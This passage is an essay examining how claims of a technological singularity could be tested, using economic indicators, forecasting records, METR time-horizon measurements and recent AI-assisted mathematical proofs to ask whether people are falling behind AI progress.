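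The teams could also fail for reasons unrelated to the singularity, such as badly written papers. They might fail on papers from 1994 too, in which case a failure in 2034 wouldn't be evidence that anything had changed. The rules don't separate results that are too numerous to follow from results that are too deep to understand, which Vinge thought was the important distinction. And the forecast could come true in 2034 and be false again in 2036 if someone found a better way to teach the subject, whereas few people think of the singularity as reversible.

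Sciences often replace a vague idea with a narrower one that can be measured, though a critic could conclude that the original claim here was never testable and that the invented version shares only its name. American statisticians generally count people without jobs as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks. Economists know that this leaves out people who have given up looking, but the figure is still useful because its definition is clear. A believer who rejects the rules in the table should be able to offer others, since someone who rejects every possible set of rules is expressing a feeling about technology rather than making a forecast.

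### Testing the machines instead

Definitions based on machine intelligence avoid some of these difficulties. A claim that a particular machine is ultraintelligent in Good's sense is easy to refute, because one intellectual activity at which a person still does better is enough. Confirming the claim would require a complete list of intellectual activities, which nobody has.

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of AI. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will come within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+, "absent defeaters". Defeaters are things that stop intelligent systems from using their abilities to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. He notes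 that his conclusion would be almost trivial if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater. Even with his narrower meaning, a believer in 2300 could explain the absence of a singularity by saying that people had not wanted to build the machines. And because the prediction allows centuries for AI to arrive, no reader of the paper will live to see it fail.

Testing these definitions doesn't require searching for a person who understands the machine. People can tell that a chess program is better than they are by losing to it. A novice who loses to two programs can find out which is stronger by having them play each other, so programs can be ranked far above human level. It would be harder to say when a machine was as far above us as we are above a mouse, since there is no unit for measuring that distance.

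The boundary is still blurred, because Chalmers has to assume that intelligence is a single thing that people can measure and compare. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Sixteen years later, people already disagree about whether it has arrived, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as human-level. It is also still unclear who counts as human, since the most intelligent person with an AI assistant sets a higher standard than the same person without one.

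*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed, which avoids comparing machines with people. Its central quantity is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when AI algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. If this number is below 1, growth slows and fizzles out. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates.

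The number is the sum of two effects of better algorithms. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with research. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first effect is 0.4, that a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8 percent, and that a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.6 percent. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.88, so progress would fizzle. If the last figure were 0.8 instead, the total would be 1.04 and progress would accelerate. In this model, machines able to design better machines might not lead to the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow, because each improvement can be harder to find than the last.

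To apply the model, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and they think it has been rising. Both numbers are very uncertain. But the claim that progress is still below the threshold is about the present, and better data could overturn it within a year. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that AI companies would need to publish.

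*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes estimating a similar quantity over a moving window of time and states in advance what would count for and against a singularity. A singularity requires a period in which the number is above 1 and no physical limit, such as power or memory, prevents it. Ruling one out requires the number to stay at or below 1 in every period, including future periods that no data can yet cover. It is therefore again harder to establish that no singularity will ever come.

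### Testing the economy instead

Nordhaus defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily businesses can replace labor and other inputs with computing. If they can do it easily, computers end up producing more computers and growth keeps rising. Otherwise, cheaper computing eventually stops mattering, because people still need things like food that computing can't replace. In one simulation, where information technology improves by 10 percent a year, growth becomes extremely high after about 70 years.

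He derived six signs to look for in American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows three of them, along with other indicators, with results last updated in July 2026.

| Sign | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily | Ambiguous | Dropped as hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
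| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped because it could point either way |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Yes | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Official figures are missing fast productivity growth | No | Dropped as hard to measure |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends and found that they would not reach the levels his model requires until about 2100 or later, so he concluded that the singularity is not near. Extending trends is an odd way to date a singularity, because a singularity consists of trends bending upward. In the discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one reader also objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly recent data and a model with strong assumptions about how technology develops. *Failed Singularity Model*,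 a post on Hanson's blog, counts four of the six predictions as rejected. But even if Nordhaus's model is wrong, an economic singularity might still arrive by another route, just as a failure to find Neptune would not have been enough to refute Newton's theory of gravity.

For the fourth sign, Nordhaus took a falling ratio of capital to output as evidence against a singularity. The Stanford researchers argue that in an economy run by machines, each unit of capital might produce more and more, so the ratio could fall during a real transformation. If both a rise and a fall can count in favor of a singularity, the test is no better than the psychoanalyst's explanations, and the researchers were right to drop it.

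Of the lab's 12 indicators, two show strong evidence, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It rates each indicator by comparing it with simulations based on data up to 2019. Those simulations assume that any trend stopped in 2010, so a series that keeps rising as before can count as strong evidence, and both of the strong indicators are continuing old trends.

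Economists also disagree about growth, but both sides could tell 2 percent from 20 percent. Fortune (2026) quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who inferred that AI was making a large contribution to productivity because output in the information and communication industries was rising while employment there fell. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated that American productivity grew by about 1.9 percent in 2025, slightly below its long-run average.

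Some people state the threshold as a doubling time. An economy that grows by 20 percent a year doubles in 3.8 years, while one that grows by 2 percent takes 35. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used doubling times to define a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The threshold has to apply to world output because a single country can grow quickly for unrelated reasons. Guyana's economy, for example, grew by more than 60 percent in 2022 after the country began to export oil.

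A statistician who has never followed a line of AI research can check growth figures without asking who understands what. The definition still needs a deadline before a forecast can fail, and the 20 percent threshold is as much a convention as 60 results out of 100. Growth is also a different test from whether humans can keep up. An economy could grow by 20 percent a year using machines that engineers understand completely, and growth could be only 2 percent even if nobody understood the machines.

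Forecasting websites handle the remaining vagueness with resolution rules, which specify before anyone bets what will settle a question. A question based on Nordhaus's threshold might be whether inflation-adjusted American GDP will grow by at least 20 percent in any year before 2045, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's first annual estimate. Later revisions to the estimate would not change the answer. Someone could write a question about human understanding just as carefully, but no government office publishes an annual figure for how much new technology people can explain.

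## What can be measured, and are people falling behind?

Nobody can directly measure how well people follow technical progress, so the evidence has to come from *proxies*, or measurable stand-ins. Forecasters' records are a proxy for the ability to predict, and the delay before people understand new theorems is a proxy for understanding. Researchers can also check whether experts can still judge how good the newest machines are. People can score badly on any of these without having reached a limit, because the test was poor, time was short, or a company kept something secret.

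### The symptoms Vinge watched for

Vinge suggested signs to watch for long before anyone collected such figures. In his 1998 replies, he imagined himself in 2050, explaining why it had been obvious all along that the singularity would never come. The likeliest reason he could think of was that software would fail to make good use of better hardware, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, every tenfold improvement in hardware adds only the same fixed amount to what software can do.

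Large software projects would sometimes fail even if the singularity was on its way, so Vinge looked for a better sign of its approach in how people built their largest systems. If people kept designing these systems step by step, as engineers do, he would bet on Murphy's law over the singularity. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he added that programming might come to resemble evolution, embryology or teaching.

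This symptom appeared at nearly the predicted time. In 2012 a neural network trained on labeled photographs won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the most powerful AI systems now get their abilities from training. Engineers write the code that trains a language model, but nobody writes the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Researchers have to study the finished model by experiment, much as biologists study an animal. Engineers have to understand a program to design it step by step, but they can train a model without understanding how it works. People may still learn to explain trained models.

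Vinge's second symptom was that the most effective research organizations would stop suffering from crippling shortages of skilled people. In 2025 AI companies were still offering some researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, so experienced people were scarce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked a panel about hiring at 15 top technology companies. The median expert, however, expected people with a year or less of experience to stay at about the same small share of new hires, and some panelists gave AI as a reason.

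The third symptom was "true, persistent technological unemployment", rather than jobs moving from one sector to another. A version of his earlier essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), predicted that machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive part to an ever smaller elite. AI now does a good deal of professional work, including programming, but there is no clear sign yet that large numbers of people have lost their jobs to it and been unable to find others.

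*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) also lists signs that the singularity is failing to arrive. Software projects fail so badly that nobody can use more advanced hardware, so demand for it falls and manufacturers stop improving it. The AI boom has instead increased demand for chips.

Most of these signs concern the approach of superhuman intelligence, which Vinge used to define the singularity. They could all appear while people still followed every development. The exception is a rule that Vinge credited to Steve Edelson, that the number of important insights "not being made is increasing exponentially with time". In 2007 Vinge blamed this on the speed of technical progress and "the failure of merely human minds to keep up". So he thought people were already falling behind in one sense, even though no superhuman machine existed. He expected that they might begin to catch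 up if progress slowed.

Nobody can count the insights that people haven't had. Some come to light later, when someone makes a discovery that people had had the tools to make for decades. AI has begun to make such discoveries in mathematics, which suggests that people had missed a good deal. To test Edelson's law, someone would have to work out when each discovery first became possible and check whether the number of missed discoveries had been growing.

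In a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) said he was keeping to his window of 2005 to 2030. He thought people had a better chance of learning about the run-up to the singularity than about what came after it, and that they were "in a position to keep up with early events".

### Surprised forecasters

There are records of how well people predict the machines they are building now, but whether a superhuman mind would be unpredictable is a separate question.

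In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been settled. Four of those questions concerned progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

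| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so it is fairer to count the superforecasters' errors as one large mistake than as four. Multiplying their probabilities for the four outcomes gives about 1 in 32,000, but that would be their forecast for all four together only if the outcomes were independent.

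Both groups also made large mistakes in the other direction, expecting clean technology to advance faster than it did. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median specialist predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A surprise about AI is therefore weak evidence that people are falling behind, since the same people were just as surprised by a technology that barely advanced.

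The methods used seem to explain part of the failure. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

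Forecasts over a single year have gone better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, who made predictions for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40 percent and the best score was 40.7 percent. They were also nearly right about a test of machine-learning research, but expected 62 percent on a cybersecurity test where the result was 82 percent. They did worse outside the tests, predicting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

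If people were losing the ability to predict AI, forecasts made the same distance ahead should become less accurate from year to year. Comparing the tournament with the 2025 survey can't show whether this is happening, because the forecasters, the questions and the time spans all differed. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel that questions the same people repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

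One of the panel's questions uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's "time horizon" as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A stricter version requires the model to succeed 80 percent of the time. On April 20, 2026, the longest horizon by the stricter version was 1.5 hours. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert thought it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

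The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double in about seven months, but it had recently been doubling about every four. Anyone who extended the recent trend to December would have predicted a horizon of more than six hours, which would have been more accurate than the experts' median. Extending a trend requires no special understanding of AI, so the experts' error looks more like a cautious choice of trend than a limit on human foresight.

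The panel had also considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems each with a million-dollar prize. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance is the same each year for 15 years, that is about 6 percent a year. AI solved or helped to solve one in November 2026, about a year after the forecast was published. The experts were right that this was more likely than not, but it happened sooner than they expected.

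Surprises like these lead some people to revise their views publicly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. His earlier expectation failed, but he noticed the evidence and changed his mind, which is part of keeping up. People who were not surprised also have less reason to write about it.

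Revisions can also go too far. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her January forecast. At the time of that forecast, the best model could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time, and her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable, but her original forecast now looks quite good.

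Surveys of AI researchers have moved in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The change may reflect real progress, but 2047 was 24 years away when they answered, and forecasters have long tended to place such machines 15 to 25 years away.

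The overall trend has been much smoother than these surprises suggest. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A combined index can rise steadily while nobody knows which theorem AI will prove next, just as insurers can predict how many houses will burn down in a year without knowing which ones. Kurzweil made the same distinction between computing power in general and particular wireless standards.

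The trend may now be accelerating. METR estimates that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend.

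These numbers depend on how Epoch built the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can show whether one model is better than another but not by how much. A model that made scientific breakthroughs in 1 percent of its attempts would already transform the world, and going from 1 to 2 percent would matter less than going from 0 to 1. If the essay is right, a steady rise in the index doesn't show that the underlying ability is rising steadily, and forecasters who extend the trend may correctly predict a score without knowing what a model with that score can do.

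### How long does an explanation take?

Mathematics is a good field for measuring comprehension lag because each theorem has a date, and checking a proof is separate from explaining it. AI produced several famous results in 2026, and people could follow some of them much sooner than others.

| Result | Made public | Checked | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved | May 2026 | By nine mathematicians, in May | Those who checked it could at least follow the argument |
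| Jacobian conjecture disproved | By July 2026 | Almost at once | Tao published an explanation in July |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis disproved | October 26 | By computer, on release | Simpler proofs by the end of October |
| Riemann hypothesis proved | November 20 | Confirmed on November 21 | Incomplete on November 25 |

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). A company may ask outside mathematicians to check a proof before announcing it, so the dates in the table don't show how long the work took.

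The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. According to the conjecture, another rule of the same kind can undo such a rule if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the rule, is the same nonzero number everywhere. The AI model Fable helped find a counterexample for lists of three numbers. A mathematician can check it by computing the determinant to confirm that it meets this condition, then confirming that the rule turns two different lists into the same one, which means no other rule can recover both.

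Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. People therefore knew that the conjecture was false before they had a good explanation of why the counterexample worked. Tao's word "digestion" fits the work of finding that explanation. The counterexample is also the kind of missed insight that Edelson's law is about, because mathematicians could have checked it decades earlier if anyone had thought of it.

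The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a puzzle that gives a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no choices, and asks whether any set of choices satisfies them all. According to the hypothesis, the time any method needs must, in the worst cases, grow exponentially with the number of choices. OpenAI released a refutation on October 26, along with a computer-checked proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. He wrote this in October, so they took at most five days.

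Simplifying a proof is better evidence of understanding than confirming that it is correct, because simplifying requires knowing which parts are unnecessary. The researchers may have had help from AI, in which case they might not have kept up without it. Counting from the release date also leaves out an earlier delay, since Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) says that an internal Claude model had found the core of its own refutation on October 16.

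The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case so far. It tightly limits how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge announced on November 20 that he and Claude had proved it, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community as saying it had "full confidence" in the proof.

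Alpöge released the proof without an ordinary paper. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called the proof "unreadable to humans" in its headline. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported more carefully on November 25 that it still lacked a complete human explanation. One person reading a line per second without a break could finish the proof in about six and a half months, so it is far shorter than the 200-terabyte proof about coloring numbers. But reading every line would probably be a poor way to understand it, because formal proofs spell out steps that a mathematician would skip.

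Alpöge also understands part of it already. In his account, as retold by MoveTheNeedle.news, he started in a simpler area of mathematics and then steered the work toward one where he could try combining two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. He could presumably explain the strategy before anyone had written out the details for human readers. For now, the missing explanation is better evidence that people have had too little time than that they have reached the limit of what they can understand.

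Proofs written by people have taken much longer to absorb. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians were still publishing full accounts of it in 2006. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted some 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, and ten years later specialists still disagreed about whether they did. If the Riemann proof had no good explanation by 2030, the delay would be long but not unprecedented. It would be more worrying if mathematicians had worked on it steadily with good teaching material and still couldn't say why the argument succeeds.

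All four results are famous, so they are a poor sample. Experts drop other work to read a disproof of a 1946 conjecture, but an unknown lemma may go unread for years. There is a small hint of this in the Riemann archive, which also proves a more general statement about a family of related functions, but the endorsement that MoveTheNeedle.news describes was for the classical conjecture.

If people are falling behind in mathematics, the delay should appear first among ordinary results. There seems to be no good record of how long those results wait for a reader. The number of experts needed would grow quickly, since giving a thousand results the same treatment as the unit distance disproof would take 9,000 checks by mathematicians. Computer checking can remove most of that work, but mathematicians would still have to explain the results. Even a long backlog could just mean that nobody cared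 about the results, as was true of many mathematical papers long before AI.

### Can people still tell how good the machines are?

People trying to follow AI need to know what the latest systems can do. METR's time horizon was meant to express this in terms anyone could understand, and it depends on people at every stage. METR times human experts as they attempt a large set of tasks, then tests which of those tasks a model can complete.

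By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model succeeds at nearly every task in a test, it fails too rarely to show where its limit lies. Cotra reported that the model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval runs from tasks that take less than a working day to tasks that take more than a working week.

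METR responded with longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. They also write in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong recalculated METR's time horizons, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. METR had averaged only the successful human attempts. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, so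 METR's data show how fast the models are improving more reliably than how good they are.

However, equal doublings in time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Better statistics can correct for this, so it is a flaw in the method rather than a limit on the people using it.

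The time it takes to measure human performance is a harder problem. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach about 600 hours in early 2028, or 3.6 months of full-time work. From then on, a person who started a task of that length on the day a model was released would still be working on it when the horizon doubled again. METR could time people in advance or rely on estimates, and the trend may not last that long. But comparing models with human working time makes the measure slow to update, even though it also makes it easy to understand. People would then have trouble measuring the machines even if they could understand everything the machines did.

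Tasks without a clear right answer are a more direct test of human judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On these tasks, people could still recognize poor work.

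As in Baig and colleagues' comparison of research proposals, the grading would become unreliable if the designs got too good for the graders to judge. METR could check for this by running some of the rejected tests to see whether they revealed anything. If experts regularly dismissed work that later proved valuable, and kept doing so after careful study, that would be evidence of a human limit. Nothing in the reported results suggests this has happened.

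Secrecy already prevents outsiders from following part of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which contains the estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. Readers who can't follow the argument without that evidence are limited by missing information rather than by their own minds, and could follow it better if Anthropic released the evidence.

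The material METR could publish still surprised specialists. A week later, Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realized, and was improving faster. He had been wrong about the present as well as the future, and being wrong about the present is closer to the ordinary meaning of falling behind. Some of what he had missed was inside a private company.

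But secrecy is only part of the difficulty. METR saw the redacted evidence and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it, because they were trying to work out how fast Anthropic would have advanced without AI's help and had no version of the company working without AI for comparison.
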